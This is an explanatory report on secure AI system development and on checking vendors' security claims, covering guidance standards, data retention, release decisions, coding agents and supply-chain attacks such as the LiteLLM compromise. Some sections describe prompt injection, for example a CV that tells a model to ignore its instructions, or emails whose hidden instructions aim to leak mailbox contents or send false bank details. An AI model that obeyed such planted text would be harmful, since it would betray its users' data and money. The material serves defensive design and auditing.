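# Secure development of AI systems and how to verify security claims

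## What a security claim about an AI system means

A security claim about an AI system is a statement that a company protects the system and the data in it from people who want to steal, read or corrupt them. The company may be a developer, which trains a model or builds an AI system, or a vendor, which sells an AI product it may not have built. Typical claims are that thieves cannot reach the model, that customers' data stays private, and that the company tests each product before release.

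Customers, regulators and insurers mostly cannot inspect the company themselves, but they can ask for evidence, meaning a record or test result that lets an outsider check whether a protective measure exists and works. Evidence can only support or refute a claim that is specific enough to be wrong, and a one-line promise is rarely that specific.

### What there is to protect

The central part of an AI system is a model, software that learns patterns from data without a programmer spelling out the rules. Training produces the model weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

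In 2023 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), with agencies from sixteen other countries, published *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. It gives a fuller list of assets, including models, data, prompts, software, documentation, logs and internal assessments. Prompts are the text that goes into a model, both what a user types and the standing instructions that the vendor puts before it. Logs record what the system and its users did, and they need their own protection because a log of prompts is another copy of customers' data. Assessments belong on the list because an attacker could use the information they contain about a model's dangerous abilities and known failures.

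One of these assets can expose another. If a company trains a model on customer data, an attacker can sometimes reconstruct that data by sending the model enough questions. An attacker can sometimes imitate the model the same way. Securing a database therefore doesn't guarantee that the data in it is safe.

NCSC and CISA divide an AI system's life into four stages: design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, adds a fifth, end of life. In design, the company decides what to build and writes a threat model, a list of what it must protect, from whom, and by which routes an attack could come. In development, it gathers data and outside components and trains the model. Deployment makes the system available to users, operation and maintenance means monitoring and updating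 it, and end of life means disposing of the data and weights. A claim can be true at one stage and no longer true at the next. Because a test result applies only to the version tested, ETSI recommends repeating security tests after any major update, as for a new model.

### Security and safety

People often use "AI safety" and "AI security" to mean the same thing. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) separates them by intent. Safety is a system's ability to avoid unintended harm. Security is its ability to withstand deliberate attacks and to preserve three properties: confidentiality (only authorized people can read the data), integrity (nobody has tampered with it) and availability (the system works when people need it). A system can be safe but insecure, like a self-driving car that drives well but can be hijacked remotely, or secure but unsafe, like a medical system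 that leaks no data but gives biased advice.

A message sent over a noisy line illustrates the difference between accidental errors and deliberate attacks. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number calculated from the message. The receiver repeats the calculation, and a mismatch shows that noise garbled something. The checksum is useless against an intelligent attacker, who can alter the message and calculate a new checksum to match. To detect deliberate changes, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key. Similarly, an AI system's good results on ordinary inputs are weak evidence of how it will handle inputs that an attacker has chosen.

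*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) distinguishes safety from security differently. It judges the safety of the whole system, including people, by the risk that a society will tolerate. It judges security at a boundary, often around a single component, by a policy that the owner wrote. By that test, much of what AI companies publish as safety frameworks is really about security. The two accounts can classify the same case differently, but asking who wrote the policy is more useful for reading company claims. A company can make a security claim true by drawing the boundary tightly.

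Security and safety often overlap in practice. If an attacker hijacks a car and it crashes, a security failure has caused a safety failure. A safety flaw can also weaken security, since a model that accepts its input too readily is easier for an attacker to steer. Safety often depends on security, but a well-guarded model can still give dangerous advice.

### What AI adds to ordinary software security

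*Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, by Lai and Spring of CISA, points out that AI is a type of software and that ordinary security practice comes first. An attacker who wants a model to give wrong answers can craft a deceptive input, or break into the server through a known flaw and change the answers there. Defences specific to AI therefore matter mainly when the rest of the system is already secure, and a vendor that describes only those defences has not addressed the easier attack, which is breaking into the server.

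One problem specific to AI is that a model learns its behaviour from data. In ordinary software, a reviewer can read the code and find the rule that produces a result, but a model has no such rule written in its code. An attacker can change what the model does without touching the code by adding malicious examples to its training data, which is called data poisoning. ETSI expects developers to discover such poisoning only after training, if at all, so it requires them to document where public training data came from.

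The other problem is that instructions and data arrive in the same channel. Older software had a version of this problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and a poorly written program runs it. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which passes the typed text to the database separately so that the database can never treat it as a command. The NCSC's David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent. A model receives one stream of text and predicts what comes next, and nothing inside the model marks some parts of the text as instructions and others as data.

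Suppose a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve an interview. The model may comply. In this attack, called prompt injection, text that a model reads gives it instructions its user never intended. David C doubts that anyone will ever eliminate prompt injection, and advises limiting the damage instead. A system that reads email from strangers should have no access to powerful tools, whatever the email contains. Claims that a product stops prompt injection therefore deserve suspicion, but a tester can check a claim that an assistant cannot send money or delete files.

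### From a promise to a fact

Between a company's words and the state of the world lie five steps. Take a developer that promises to guard its weights:

1. **Commitment.** The developer announces in public that only staff who need the weights can reach them.
2. **Written policy.** An internal rule lays down who may ask for access and who decides.
3. **Control.** The storage system refuses every request until a second person approves it. A control is a specific measure that prevents or detects a failure.
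4. **Record that the control operated.** A log lists each request, approval and refusal over the year.
5. **Outcome.** Nobody copied the weights without permission.

Evidence for one step does not prove the next. A press office can publish a commitment that no engineer has heard of, and staff or management can ignore a policy. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *FTC’s OkCupid/Match Case Signals Return to Section 5 Deception Complaints* summarises a case in which the US Federal Trade Commission accused the dating service OkCupid and its owner Match of not doing what users had been promised. According to the complaint, the company told users that it would share their data only with listed categories of recipients and would let them opt out, but it did neither.

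A control may work on the day of an inspection but be switched off at other times. Its operating effectiveness is whether it worked throughout a stated period, which only records from that period can show. Even a full year of clean records does not prove that the control achieved its intended outcome. The approval system may have handled every request correctly while an old copy of the weights sat on a test machine that the system did not cover.

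The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes the same distinctions in its definition of a *security control assessment*, which tests how far controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". An assessor can reach one of these three findings without the others.

A good outcome also doesn't show that a control worked. If a developer has found no sign that its weights were stolen, the control may have worked, nobody may have tried to steal them, or the developer may have missed the theft. Most security outcomes are the absence of an event, which no record can prove directly, so the practical approach is to work out which record would disprove the claim and look for it.

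### A promise about customer prompts, taken apart

Pellmore, a fictional vendor, sells an assistant that drafts replies to business email. The assistant runs on a model that a separate developer hosts. Pellmore's website states, "We delete customer prompts after 30 days and never train on them."

Nearly every word in the sentence needs a definition. "We" may or may not include the developer and the cloud host. "Prompts" may leave out the model's replies, attached files and any scores that a filter calculated from them. "Delete" can mean removal from the customer's screen or from every disk. The 30 days might start when a prompt arrives or when the customer presses a button. The two halves of the sentence are also independent, so Pellmore could train on a prompt on day 2 and still delete it on day 30.

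A testable version of the promise splits it into separate statements, each with its scope (the systems, period and risks it covers). The figures are invented too.

| Testable statement | Systems | Period | Exceptions | Record that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The live service holds no prompt or reply more than 30 days after receipt | Main database, attached files, search index | Every day of the contract year | Chats that a user chose to save | A stored prompt with a receipt date 31 or more days back |
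| Backups drop each prompt within a further 30 days | Nightly and offline backups | Every day of the contract year | A court's preservation order | A test restore that brings back an expired prompt |
| Only prompts that a filter flagged for abuse stay longer, for two years at most | Abuse-review store | From flag to deletion | Open legal cases | An unflagged prompt in the store, or one older than two years |
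| Subcontractors delete on the same 30-day schedule | The developer's logs, cloud host, error-tracking tools | From each subcontractor's first day | Each subcontractor's own abuse and legal exceptions | An account setting that keeps logs for 90 days, or an old prompt in an error report |
| No prompt enters training, at Pellmore or at a subcontractor | Training datasets, feedback files | Since the service began | Customers who opted in | A dataset's source list that names the prompt store |

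People forget about backups, and good security practice makes it harder to delete prompts from them. NCSC and CISA advise companies to keep critical resources in offline backups, where removing individual prompts is awkward.

Providers' rules for handling customer data have realistic exceptions. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* sets a default of deletion within 30 days for business customers who use its models through an API (the interface by which one company's software calls another's). If a safety filter flags a chat, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the filter's scores for up to seven. It keeps feedback for five years. OpenAI does not train on API data unless the customer opts in, and by default it keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer where the law or the prevention of harm requires it. Some features store content until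 the customer deletes it, and data sent to an outside tool falls under that tool's own rules.

Even "zero data retention", an arrangement under which the company stores no prompts or replies once it has answered, has exceptions. OpenAI still retains images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, according to a footnote in its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, a customer with the arrangement can still call features it doesn't cover, such as batch processing, which keeps data for 29 days. The interface does not block these requests, so one programmer at the customer's firm can send unprotected data without noticing.

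How long text is retained also depends on the model. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a 30-day minimum for the company's most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2, with a temporary exemption for some eligible customers. Anthropic says it needs the minimum because some misuse only becomes visible across many requests. According to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read the stored text by default, a small group of approved reviewers can open it only through a controlled route, and a tamper-proof log records each access. This is far better than a bare promise because it names a control and the record that the control should leave, but a customer who has never seen the log still has to take Anthropic's word for it.

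A court can override an AI provider's usual data deletion practices. In May 2025, US magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had asked it to delete (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.13.25 Order ECF No. 551*, 2025). According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered consumer ChatGPT accounts and ordinary API customers. The duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, though in October OpenAI was still holding some data from April to September. OpenAI followed its own policy, which had always made an exception for legal duties, but a user who deleted a chat that June still did not get the deletion they expected. Customers with zero data retention were unaffected because OpenAI had none of their data to preserve.

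### Why outsiders cannot simply look

The records in Pellmore's table would settle many questions, but almost none of them could be made public. An inspector searching the database for old prompts has to see other customers' prompts. The training datasets are trade secrets. Contracts with subcontractors usually require both sides to keep information confidential.

Some evidence would also help attackers. A full account of how a developer guards its model weights could help someone plan to steal them, and a list of inputs that defeat a filter is a set of working attacks. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that frontier developers, which train the most capable models, already withhold details of their threat models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons because those details could help attackers. They consider much of the secrecy legitimate.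 They add that the material takes expertise to interpret, so publishing it would not by itself tell most readers whether a claim is true.

Secrecy also protects careless companies. A vendor that deletes every prompt on time and one whose deletion job keeps failing can make the same claim, and outsiders cannot tell them apart. Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to examine the confidential material and publish their conclusions, as financial auditors do. Certificates rest on a similar idea. The aim is assurance, the justified confidence that an independent check gives people who cannot check for themselves. Customers then depend on what the auditor saw, and when developers do give outsiders access today, it is usually under individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public.

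## Security and safety work before release

Developers must record much of the evidence that an auditor might want before a product goes on sale. Nobody can reliably reconstruct months later which web pages a developer downloaded, or what test score it meant to accept before it saw the results, so a careful developer records both as it works.

### The four guidance documents

Four public documents describe security and safety work before release. The oldest are the 2023 guidelines from NCSC and CISA, which are voluntary. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI all contributed to them, so the leading developers have known their contents from the start.

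In *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024) extended version 1.1 of NIST's general framework for writing secure software to cover AI. They give each task a high, medium or low priority, and they describe the result as a starting point and "not a checklist to follow". It covers development but not deployment or operation. NIST published a draft of version 1.2 of the framework in December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. In April, that draft was still the latest news on NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework* page.

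The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) sets out 13 principles. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, but the code is voluntary, so even the requirements bind only organisations that choose to follow it. The government wrote the code as the basis for an international standard. ETSI issued a technical specification in April 2025, with 72 provisions by its own count (ETSI, 2025), and adopted a European standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to endorse the standard and withdraw any conflicting ones. Estonia put it into force on 31 December 2025, and the Estonian catalogue lists no EU directive or regulation as its basis. The standard is almost word for word the same as the UK code, and the government has promised to keep the code in line with the standard.

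### Threat models and requirements

A threat model starts with a description of where data enters the system, who can log in, and what the model can do. People who know the system then ask what an attacker could gain at each point. Booth and colleagues list threats that a team used to ordinary software might miss, including poisoned training data, stolen weights, and prompts that overload the service. They also suggest checking that no model makes significant security decisions without a person involved.

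The threat model is a dated document that lists each threat and the response to it, including threats the company decided to accept. Teams often write one at the start and never reopen it, even when the product changes. ETSI requires developers to review the threat model whenever someone adds or changes a setting, so one with no revisions since launch is a warning sign. Booth and colleagues give high priority to having someone who did not work on the design check it against the requirements.

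Security requirements restate the threat model as claims that a test can disprove. Developers need to write them before training because retraining a large model is slow and expensive. ETSI wants a risk assessment even earlier, when a company is deciding whether to build the system, and tells developers to manage the risk from functions that the product doesn't need. For example, if an assistant only has to read text, a model that also accepts images gives attackers another way in.

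Developers mostly have to set their own safety requirements. NCSC and CISA exclude tests for safety and fairness from their scope, and Booth and colleagues deal only with cybersecurity risk. A developer might require, for example, that the model never give working instructions for a nerve agent, whoever asks. The developer should record the requirements in a numbered list, dated before the training run, with an owner for each item. A list written after training tends to describe what the model already does. Companies sometimes have good reasons to waive a requirement, and NIST asks them in its framework to justify each waiver.

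### Training data

Booth and colleagues added one entire practice, PW.3, to NIST's general framework. Under PW.3, developers confirm the integrity of data before using it for training, testing, fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), or aligning the model (training it to behave as the developer intends).

The high-priority task is to analyse the data for signs of poisoning, tampering, bias and lack of variety. Suitable methods include software that flags unusual entries, filters that remove unwanted text, and manual review of samples. Developers can use the same filters for safety, for instance to remove weapon-making instructions. At medium priority, developers should track the data's provenance (its recorded origin and history) and list any data of unknown origin. Another medium-priority task is to include examples of attacks in the training and testing data so that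 the model learns to resist them.

ETSI recommends that developers record at least the address of each web page they copy and the date and time they copied it. If a researcher later reports that attackers altered a popular website for two days in May, a developer can use these records to check whether it copied the site on those days. An entry such as "web crawl, spring" would be too vague for this. Keeping the copied data also lets engineers search it for the cause of a fault they discover later.

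Developers often save time by downloading a well-known public dataset and trusting its reputation. They then have a record of the dataset's name but no evidence that anyone checked the copy they used.

### Separate environments

An environment is a set of machines and accounts that a company uses for one purpose, such as training, testing or serving customers. ETSI requires dedicated environments for development and tuning, with technical barriers between them. It also requires "least privilege" in these environments: each person and program gets only the access its job needs. ETSI allows training data that isn't public only in the training and development environments.

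Booth and colleagues recommend storing model weights, training data, and reward models separately. A reward model scores the main model's answers during training, so anyone who can alter it can change what the main model learns. They also recommend monitoring continuously for passwords left in readable files and for unexpected changes to models.

To set up these barriers, the company needs an inventory of its data, machines and staff roles. This work produces access lists and activity logs. Well-meaning employees often get around the barriers, as when an engineer who can't reproduce a customer's problem copies real data to a laptop. The access list still looks correct because the laptop isn't on it, so to find the copy, someone has to search for data in places where it shouldn't be.

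### Code review and default settings

In code review, a second person reads a change before it becomes part of the product. Programmers usually submit the change as a pull request, which shows the old and new lines together and records who commented and who approved. Booth and colleagues let each organisation decide whether people, automated tools or both do the checking, but give high priority to doing the checks it chooses. They want the checks to cover models as well. NCSC and CISA explain that this matters because a file of weights from outside can contain code that runs when someone loads it.

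Reviewers under pressure approve changes without reading them, and approval records often show this. For example, if someone approved 2,000 new lines after 20 seconds, the developer required a review but the reviewer did not read the code.

Default settings matter because many customers never change them. NCSC and CISA would ideally make the most secure setting the only option, and where customers have a choice, they want the default to protect against common threats. The company reviews every setting that affects security, picks a safe value and writes it down. Vendors often skip this and instead ship the settings that make a demonstration go smoothly and describe the safe ones in a manual. Customers can catch this without the vendor's help by installing the product and reading its settings.

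### Deciding whether to release

Before a release, somebody has to compare the test results and the list of unfixed flaws with the requirements. NCSC and CISA say that companies should release a system only after "appropriate and effective security evaluation", which includes red teaming, where testers act as attackers. Booth and colleagues ask for written criteria and for new tests whenever a developer retrains a model or adds a data source. Because many companies think about withdrawing a model or going back to an earlier version only after something has gone wrong, they also want criteria for those decisions.

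The record should contain the criteria, dated before the tests, the results, any exceptions, and the name of the person who decided whether to release. The easiest way to cheat is to relax a criterion after a bad result. Another way is to release with a promise to fix the flaw later and then never fix it.

None of the four documents calls for a named person with the power to refuse a release. The closest is a suggestion from Booth and colleagues that companies consider human approval for security checks above a risk threshold. This is a serious gap, because a company can ignore a release criterion that nobody has the power to enforce. The person needs enough authority that the head of the product can't quietly overrule them, and their bonus shouldn't depend on the launch date. The best evidence that someone has this power is a record of them using it. If nobody has ever refused or delayed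 a release, it is at least as likely that the approval is a formality as that every product was excellent.

### What the documents demand and what they leave open

The table compares how firmly each document treats each step. The UK code and the ETSI standard share a column because their provisions match.

| Step | NCSC and CISA | Booth and colleagues (NIST) | UK code and ETSI |
|---|---|---|---|
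| Threat model | Advice, with documented decisions | High priority | Requirement to analyse threats; recommendation to cover attacks specific to AI |
| Data checks | "Appropriate checks" | High priority; provenance medium | Requirement to check data and document public sources; recommendation to log addresses and dates |
| Separate environments | "Appropriate segregation" | High priority | Requirement, with technical controls |
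| Code review | No mention; advice on safer languages and coding practices | High priority, method left to the company | No mention |
| Default settings | Most secure option | Medium priority | No rule; requirement to assess the risk of new settings |
| Testing before release | Advice to release only after evaluation | High priority; criteria medium | Requirement to test, with no pass mark; recommendation to use independent testers |
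| Person who can refuse | No mention | No mention | No mention |

ETSI's requirements look the firmest, but several let the company decide how much protection is enough. Developers must give confidential weights "proportionate protections". Organisations that run AI systems must choose controls in line with their own tolerance for risk and may take cost into account, so a company with a high tolerance can comply with very few controls. Another provision requires systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks" without limiting which attacks. Given the doubts about whether prompt injection can ever be eliminated, no vendor of a language model can honestly claim to meet this provision in full.

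ETSI EN 304 223 entitles outsiders to very little of the evidence about a developer's security work. The developer must publish a policy for reporting flaws and release cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints of files) for any model components it shares. Sharing test findings with the organisation that runs the system is only recommended ("should"), and showing customers the log of prompt changes is optional ("can"). A claim to follow the standard is therefore weak without a list of provisions and the record behind each one. ETSI refers readers to a companion document, TS 104 216, for guidance on assessing compliance with the provisions.

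### An assistant that can send email

Suppose Pellmore, the fictional vendor from the previous section, now wants its email assistant to send replies as well as draft them. It has to protect the contents of each customer's mailbox, the customer's reputation, and its own logs. It considers attacks by strangers who know a customer's address, thieves with a stolen Pellmore password, and dishonest staff. It leaves out anyone who has already taken over the customer's email account, because that person can read and send the customer's email without the assistant.

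| Attack | Control | Record |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's email contains hidden instructions to include other people's messages in the reply | The software gives the model only the conversation it is answering | For each draft, a list of the messages that the model received |
| Hidden instructions tell the assistant to email false bank details to the accounts department | Ordinary code outside the model blocks any recipient who isn't already in the conversation | A log of each blocked attempt and its address |
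| The assistant writes something harmful to a permitted recipient | The customer approves each message; automatic sending is off by default | The exact text on screen, who approved it, and how long they had it open |
| A draft contains an image link with private text in its web address, which leaks when a mail program loads the image | The software strips images and new links from drafts | A copy of each link it removed |
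| An intruder or employee rewrites the assistant's standing instructions | A second person approves every change | The old and new wording, with both names |
| A thief uses Pellmore's own access to read many mailboxes | Each access key opens one mailbox and expires within an hour | A log of keys issued and mailboxes opened |

The rule about recipients alone would not keep private mail from leaking in the first attack in the table, because the attacker wrote the original email and is therefore a permitted recipient. Pellmore can reduce this risk by keeping the rest of the mailbox away from the model while it writes to that person. The assistant then can't look up a date in another conversation, so Pellmore has to decide whether the protection is worth making the assistant less useful.

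All of these controls work outside the model, so hidden instructions to the model can't disable them. They fit the guidance from NCSC and CISA, which advise restricting the actions that an AI component can trigger and asking users to opt in to riskier capabilities. ETSI also requires that an AI system have only the permissions on other systems that its function needs.

Human approval is probably the weakest control in the table. Somebody with 200 replies to approve each day will soon approve them without reading. ETSI requires companies that rely on human oversight to support it with technical measures, and recording how long each draft is on screen is a start. Pellmore could also occasionally show willing test users an obviously wrong draft and count how many approve it. Pellmore's promise to delete prompts after 30 days has to cover the approval record too.

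Before testing, Pellmore writes down its release criterion. Across 2,000 test emails with hidden instructions, no message may be sent without approval, and no draft may contain a secret that testers planted elsewhere in the mailbox. Pellmore also names its head of security as the person who can refuse the release.

### When AI writes the code

Booth and colleagues did not distinguish between code written by people and code written by AI, because they assumed a company should check all of it before use. Checking all of it was easier in 2024. Coding agents are AI systems that read a project's files, edit them and run tests with little supervision. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's report that agents generate 75% of its new code, and a 2026 survey in which 68% of more than 15,000 professional developers used such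 agents daily at work. People review a falling share of the output because there is too much to read. A company can still require a second person to read every change, but that person may only glance at it.

Sun and colleagues tested whether agents copy security flaws from surrounding code. In one experiment, agents wrote 96 small web applications in projects that already contained unrelated applications. The researchers kept the task the same but made secure and insecure versions of the existing applications. In the other experiment, agents filled in missing code at the location of a known flaw in real C and C++ projects, while similar code elsewhere in the project was either safer or less safe. The agents ran on recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

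Every agent wrote less secure code when the existing code was insecure. The effect was small for the web applications, where insecure neighbouring code cut the share of correct and secure results by an average of 3.4% compared with no neighbouring code. In the C and C++ projects, the average gap between results with safer and less safe surrounding code was 35.4%. The researchers chose places where programmers had already made a dangerous mistake, so this figure shows how strongly agents imitate existing code, not the general defect rate of AI-written code.

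Telling the agents to be careful reduced the copying but did not stop it. When the researchers asked agents to check their own flawed code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. They could often recognise the mistake but didn't look for it while writing. A separate review step in which an agent only searches for flaws should therefore catch many of them before a person reads the change. A company that relies on this also needs to measure false alarms, because people stop reading warnings that are usually wrong.

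Field studies of pull requests show mixed results for review. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, 2026) examined more than 33,000 pull requests from AI agents and found 675 that concerned security. These repeatedly introduced the same few weaknesses, such as injection flaws, and maintainers accepted many of the flawed ones. They often rejected pull requests for other reasons, such as missing tests or a lack of follow-up.

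*The Quiet Contributions* (2026) found that 98.53% of "silent" AI pull requests, those without discussion, left the number of vulnerabilities in the project unchanged. That figure includes any request that fixed one flaw and added another, and the remaining 1.47% could still add up when agents submit thousands of changes. The study also found that a request's effect on security had no influence on whether maintainers accepted it. At least for these requests, acceptance is poor evidence that anybody checked the security of the code.

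These results suggest that fixing old flaws matters more than it used to, because agents use existing code as a template, and new web applications were safer when written alongside secure code than with no existing code nearby. The results also suggest that human reviewers should spend their limited time on the code where a mistake would do the most harm, which at Pellmore would be the code that decides who may receive a message. Besides the approval, the review record should show whether an agent wrote the change, which automated checks ran, and whether a person read it.

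### Does any of this reduce vulnerabilities?

A common complaint is that guidelines like these produce paperwork without improving the software. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for US federal agencies, made a similar complaint in January 2026 when it cancelled its requirement that software suppliers attest to following selected practices from NIST's framework. OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) called the requirement "unproven and burdensome" and said that it had put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Agencies may still ask for the attestation.

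Lipner disagreed in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, writing on behalf of the software industry group SAFECode. He argued that the attestation form wasn't especially burdensome, because a company with a mature security programme already produces the records as it works. He expects more paperwork if each agency now creates its own form. He may be right about the burden, but he also concedes part of the complaint. Suppliers only had to state that they followed the practices and did not have to produce the records, so the form gave agencies very little evidence.

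Studies of whether these practices work have had mixed results. *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022) used the OpenSSF Scorecard, an automated tool that rates open-source projects on practices such as code review. Projects with higher scores had more reported vulnerabilities, though the scores explained only 9% to 12% of the variation. One possible reason for the higher counts is that careful teams look harder for vulnerabilities and report more of what they find.

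In *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, Zahan and Williams (2025) repeated the work on about 146,000 JavaScript packages. They also counted flaws in the components each package relied on, and allowed for differences in age, size and popularity. This time higher scores went with fewer open vulnerabilities. Code review was among the practices with the strongest links to security outcomes, although the direction of those links varied with the outcome. The newer study deserves more weight because it is much larger and better designed, but it can't rule out that good teams both follow the practices and write better code. The Scorecard also measures some practices crudely, and can reward the kind of paperwork that critics have in mind. In the version the 2022 study used, a project got credit for a security policy if it had a file called SECURITY.md.

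The clearest evidence comes from writing code in the programming language Rust instead of C or C++. In C and C++, a program can read or write memory it shouldn't touch, and attackers exploit such mistakes to take control of the computer. Rust prevents most of these mistakes automatically. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that Google found one potential memory flaw in about 5 million lines of Rust in its Android phone system, and fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million historically in Android's C and C++ code.

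These are Google's own figures, and people have had more years to find flaws in the older code. Even if the comparison is off by a factor of ten, the difference is still several hundredfold. Rust didn't slow the programmers down either. Rust changes spent about 25% less time in code review, and engineers undid medium and large ones about a quarter as often. NCSC and CISA already recommend languages that remove whole classes of flaws, and an outsider with access to the code can check which language a company used. No programming language removes prompt injection, so Pellmore would still need every control in its table.

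## Checking where data, models and code come from

Most of the software in Pellmore's product comes from other people, so Pellmore could review every line its own programmers write and still ship malware. Reviewing all of the outside software is impractical, so customers and developers mostly check where it came from and whether anyone has changed it since.

### What goes into an AI product

An AI product's supply chain is everything its maker takes from outside. Much of it is open-source packages, which are code that anyone may download and reuse. Python programmers get most of their packages from a public site called PyPI. A package usually needs other packages, which the installer fetches automatically, so a programmer who installs one package may end up with fifty.

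Many companies start from a base model trained by another developer and train it further on their own data. Datasets come from the web, public collections and commercial sellers. Labelling contractors also supply training data by paying people to write example answers or rate a model's answers.

The build system, or pipeline, is the set of automated steps that turns source code into the file customers install. It often has the credentials to publish a release. An attacker who controls it can therefore add malware without changing the source code that reviewers read.

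### Pinned versions, hashes and component lists

If a programmer asks for a package by name alone, the installer fetches the newest version. Pinning means asking for one exact version, so that a malicious new release isn't installed automatically. A pin is weaker if the publisher can change what a version label refers to. In March 2026, attackers moved existing version labels in one of the code repositories of Trivy, a popular security scanner, to a malicious release, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*.

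A cryptographic hash is a file's fingerprint. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, so comparing hashes shows whether the file has been altered. A lock file records the exact version and hash of every package a product uses, including packages that other packages depend on. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) warns that a common shortcut, the command "pip freeze", doesn't create a proper lock file because it records only names and versions.

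A hash is only as trustworthy as the place it came from. StepSecurity found that when attackers put malware into the LiteLLM package, they listed the malicious file in the package's own contents list with a correct hash. Checking the file against that list would therefore have shown a match.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of a product's components, with their versions and suppliers. The two common formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now also have fields for models and datasets, and people call a list that uses them an AI bill of materials. The list is most useful when a component is found to be bad, because a customer can search it instead of asking every engineer. It is still the supplier's own statement, and it usually covers the finished product, so it often omits tools used during development, such as a scanner that ran during the build or a plug-in on a programmer's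 laptop.

### Signatures and build provenance

A digital signature ties a hash to a person or organisation. The publisher uses a secret private key to calculate a signature from the file's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. In "keyless" signing, the signer proves its identity by logging in and receives a certificate that lasts minutes, so there is no long-lived key to steal.

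A signature on a finished file doesn't show how anyone made it. Build provenance is a record of which source code went in and which system did the building. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework from the industry-backed Open Source Security Foundation, grades it:

| Build level | What the producer needs | What it mainly protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
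| 1 | A record of how the file was built | Honest mistakes, such as building from the wrong version |
| 2 | A hosted build service that creates and signs the record | Changes to the file after the build |
| 3 | A service that also isolates each build and keeps the signing key away from the build's own steps | Tampering during the build |

These levels grade the build process, not the quality of the code. If the code contains malware, a level 3 build service will still package it and sign an accurate record of the build.

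### Verifying a signed model file

Suppose Pellmore wants to run a small model of its own that flags emails with hidden instructions. It downloads one from Torvane, another fictional developer. The Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of a model-signing tool in April 2025, and a check with it goes roughly like this:

1. **Find out who should have signed.** Pellmore gets Torvane's public key, or the name of the account that signs its models, from a source other than the download page. Otherwise an attacker who replaces the model can replace the key as well.
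2. **Download the model and its signature file.** A model is usually a folder containing weights, settings and sometimes code. The signature covers a list of all these files and their hashes.
3. **Check the signature on the list.** The tool uses the public key or certificate to confirm that the expected signer signed it. A valid signature from a stranger should fail.
4. **Recalculate every hash.** The tool compares each file in the folder with the list. A changed or missing file fails the check, and so does an extra one.
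5. **Repeat the check when the server loads the model.** Somebody may have altered the files since Pellmore downloaded them.

Step 1 is easy to do badly. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) recommends that people checking the project's software fetch the public key from one fixed entry in the project's history. Using a version label instead is more convenient, but it relies on rules that stop people from moving the label.

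If every step succeeds, Pellmore knows that someone with control of Torvane's key or account signed these files and nobody has changed them since. It doesn't know whether that person was Torvane or a thief. An old version with a known flaw would also pass, because its signature is still valid.

The check also can't show that the model is harmless or that its training data is clean. If somebody poisoned the data before training, Torvane would sign the model without knowing it was poisoned, and Pellmore's check would succeed.

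### The LiteLLM attack of March 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source package, maintained by a company of the same name, that lets a program call more than 100 language models through one interface. It has nearly 95 million downloads a month, according to TechInformed. LiteLLM is an attractive target because software that uses it usually has access keys for AI services.

The attackers probably got in through Trivy, a scanner that LiteLLM's pipeline ran to look for security flaws. On 19 March, they published a malicious version of it. The pipeline always installed the latest Trivy without pinning a version or checking its hash, according to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief, also blame two other weaknesses. All the pipeline's steps shared one environment, and the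 long-lived credentials for publishing releases were stored where the scanner could read them. LiteLLM presented entry through Trivy as its best understanding, while PyPI later stated it as fact.

On 24 March the attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 directly to PyPI at 10:39 UTC, and version 1.82.8 at 10:52. They never changed LiteLLM's public source code, so an auditor who read it would have found nothing wrong. Both versions searched for passwords, cloud access keys and similar secrets and sent them to the attackers. The malware in 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy server, but in 1.82.8 it ran whenever Python started, including during installation.

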